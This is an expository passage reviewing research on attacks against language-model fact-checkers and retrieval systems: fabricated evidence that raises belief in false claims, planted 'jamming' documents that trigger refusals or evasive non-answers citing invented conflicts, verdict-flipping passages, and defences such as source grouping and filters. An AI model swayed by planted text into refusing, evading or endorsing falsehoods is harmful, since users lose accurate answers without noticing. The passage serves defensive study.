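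Revising fabricated evidence can also make it more convincing. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write evidence for 4,800 false claims and revise it over several rounds to remove conflicts with well-known facts. Each round revised the same evidence rather than adding another false report for the tested models to read. Each model rated its belief in the claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows average ratings for the claims designed to be hardest to recognise as false.

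| Model | No evidence | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.56 | 3.69 | 3.85 |

Ratings rose by an average of 93% across all the models and levels of difficulty. Most of the rise came in the first round, before the later revisions. For the most obviously false claims, the fabricated evidence moved GPT-5 from disbelief (1.19) to indecision (2.86, slightly below the midpoint of the scale).

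These ratings do not show how models weigh false evidence against true evidence, because each claim came only with evidence in its favour. Human experts who read the fabricated evidence also judged 89.5% of it credible. A rating of 4 is therefore understandable given the evidence the model had, and the test most closely resembles a new claim that nobody else has written about.

### Blocking a sound verdict

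Research on blocking has mostly studied question-answering systems, which retrieve documents and write answers from them. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call these attacks jamming. Their attacker could add and edit a single document and see the system's answers, but did not know which model the system used. A question counted as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not after.

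Across six small open models, two sets of questions and two search programs, the attack jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions. The model usually read five documents, the jamming document and four genuine ones. A document tuned against one of these models worked on another at most 19% of the time. In a small test on larger models with ten questions each, documents tuned directly against them jammed three questions for GPT-4o-mini, one for GPT-4o and three for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

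Developers train models to decline when they lack information or when an answer might be harmful or misleading. Jamming exploits this training with a planted document that makes one of these reasons seem to apply. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a safety benchmark tended to be easier to jam. They also point out that jamming is hard to notice, because models often decline to answer anyway and a refusal contains no claim for a reader to check.

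*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack that relies entirely on models' safety rules. The planted text made models refuse between 65% and 97% of questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents. GPT-4 refused 79%. The test excluded questions that the system had already refused before the attack.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied an outcome that is harder to notice than a refusal, in which the model discusses the subject fluently but doesn't answer the question. In the paper's example, a model asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California" writes about the song but cites invented conflicts or ambiguities instead of giving an answer. Zhang and colleagues expect users to blame such a response on gaps in the sources. One planted document produced these responses in more than 79% of cases and open refusals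 in fewer than 15%. Most of the models tested were small and several years old.

A fact-checker with a label for conflicting evidence would probably apply it here. The label would be correct for the packet, which would contain passages on both sides. A reader would have no reason to suspect that one side had been invented to create the conflict.

There is less direct evidence about fact-checkers. Abdelnabi and Fritz tried to turn sound verdicts into "not enough info" by altering the genuine evidence so that it no longer settled the claim. This attack requires replacing the original text, which few outsiders can do. In the experiments with planted material, withheld verdicts were a by-product of failed attempts to flip the verdict. They made up 11% to 25% of outcomes in He and colleagues' experiments. In one test by Wu and colleagues on FEVER claims, five planted passages flipped 81% of verdicts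 and changed another 10% to "not enough information". An attack designed to block verdicts might block many more, since it only needs to create doubt. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, note that research on language models as the vulnerable part of a verification system is still comparatively limited.

### A veto for anyone who can create a conflict

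If a verifier withholds its verdict at any sign of conflict, anyone who can create a conflict can block the verdict. Rules of this kind made Xu's panel lose some correct verdicts on settled claims even when the evidence was honest. An opponent who plants evidence could choose which correct verdicts to block. For example, a politician who had made a false statement could keep it from being labelled "refuted" by arranging for one page to support it.

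A verifier that weighs the evidence is harder to block. The following table again assumes that each passage triples the odds and that the threshold is 80%. The genuine passages all support the claim and the planted ones all count against it, but the verifier cannot tell them apart.

| Genuine passages | Planted passages that block a verdict under the "any conflict" rule | Planted passages that block it under weighing | Planted passages that flip it under weighing |
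|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

Under the "any conflict" rule, one planted passage is enough to block a verdict and produce "conflicting evidence" instead, however much genuine evidence there is. If the fact-checker weighs the evidence, the number of planted passages needed grows with the amount of genuine evidence, but blocking a verdict always takes three fewer than flipping it.

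Weighing alone is not a strong defence, however, because planted passages are cheap to produce. Wu and colleagues spent an average of about 1.3 cents on each passage that fooled their own test verifier. The verifier's ability to recognise that several passages come from the same party matters more. If it counts all the planted passages as one report, four genuine passages leave the odds at 27 to 1 no matter how many false ones there are, and the verdict stands.

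The same approach helps when genuine evidence is scarce. Under these assumptions, a single report gives a probability of only 75%, so the verifier withholds a verdict until a second, independent source agrees. This leaves many true claims without a verdict because they rest on one source. For example, ridership figures for the Aldmere tram may exist only in the operator's annual report. The verifier could give an audited report more weight than an anonymous page, but it would then have to check that the report is genuine.

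### Defences that group or weigh sources

The defences that Wu and colleagues tested did not use information about who published each passage. Some grouped passages with similar content, a rough substitute for recognising a common origin. The table shows how often the attack still flipped the verdict.

| Defence | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |
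| Separate verdict on each passage, then a vote | 93% | 78% | 98% | 87% |
| Separate verdict on each of three groups, then a vote | 54% | 43% | 52% | 48% |
| Groups that include a passage from the model's memory, with the most confident group deciding | 33% | 47% | 62% | 43% |

Voting on single passages made the attack more successful on every dataset. This is probably because every planted passage takes a clear side, while many genuine ones only touch on the subject and so don't count as votes. Grouping reduced this advantage, since five similar passages in one group count as one vote. Adding the model's memory helped most on FEVER, whose claims are about general knowledge. On the scientific and health claims, adding memory did worse than the plain vote between groups, perhaps because the models' memory contained less about them.

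He et al. tested a related filter, which divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and discards suspiciously similar ones. With about eight planted items per claim, it reduced the flip rate from 42% to 26% for DEFAME and from 46% to 27% for InFact. But passages from a genuine news story that many outlets reprint are also very similar, so the filter could discard sound evidence.

Flip rates also make a defence look better than it is, because a verifier that withheld every verdict would have a flip rate of zero. For DEFAME, the filter prevented flips on about 16% of claims, but the share of claims with any kind of wrong verdict fell by only about 9 points, from 56% to 47%. The share with a withheld verdict rose from 13% to 21%, so roughly half of the prevented flips became withheld verdicts. For InFact, nearly all of the prevented flips became correct verdicts.

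Filters that examined only the writing did badly. Wu and colleagues tried one based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and it separated planted from genuine passages worse than chance. A classifier trained to detect fake news accepted nearly all the planted passages as real. Wan and colleagues had more success with a second model that judged whether the evidence seemed intended to deceive and warned the first, which consistently lowered belief in the false claims. Such a warning would also need testing on genuine evidence that argues strongly for one side, since a verifier that discounted all persuasive text could easily be kept from reaching a verdict.

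Information about the publisher is harder to imitate than a writing style, but it has been tested less against attackers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real fact-checkers also look at the source, publisher and date, which their experiments left out. Descriptions of the sources helped only a little in tests by Ge and colleagues, which involved no attacker. Park and colleagues found that retrieving several sources helped when a correct source was available to compete with the planted one, but not when there was none. Without a correct source, a verifier could treat pages from unknown publishers as insufficient evidence until an independent source confirms them, but this would also delay correct verdicts on new events.
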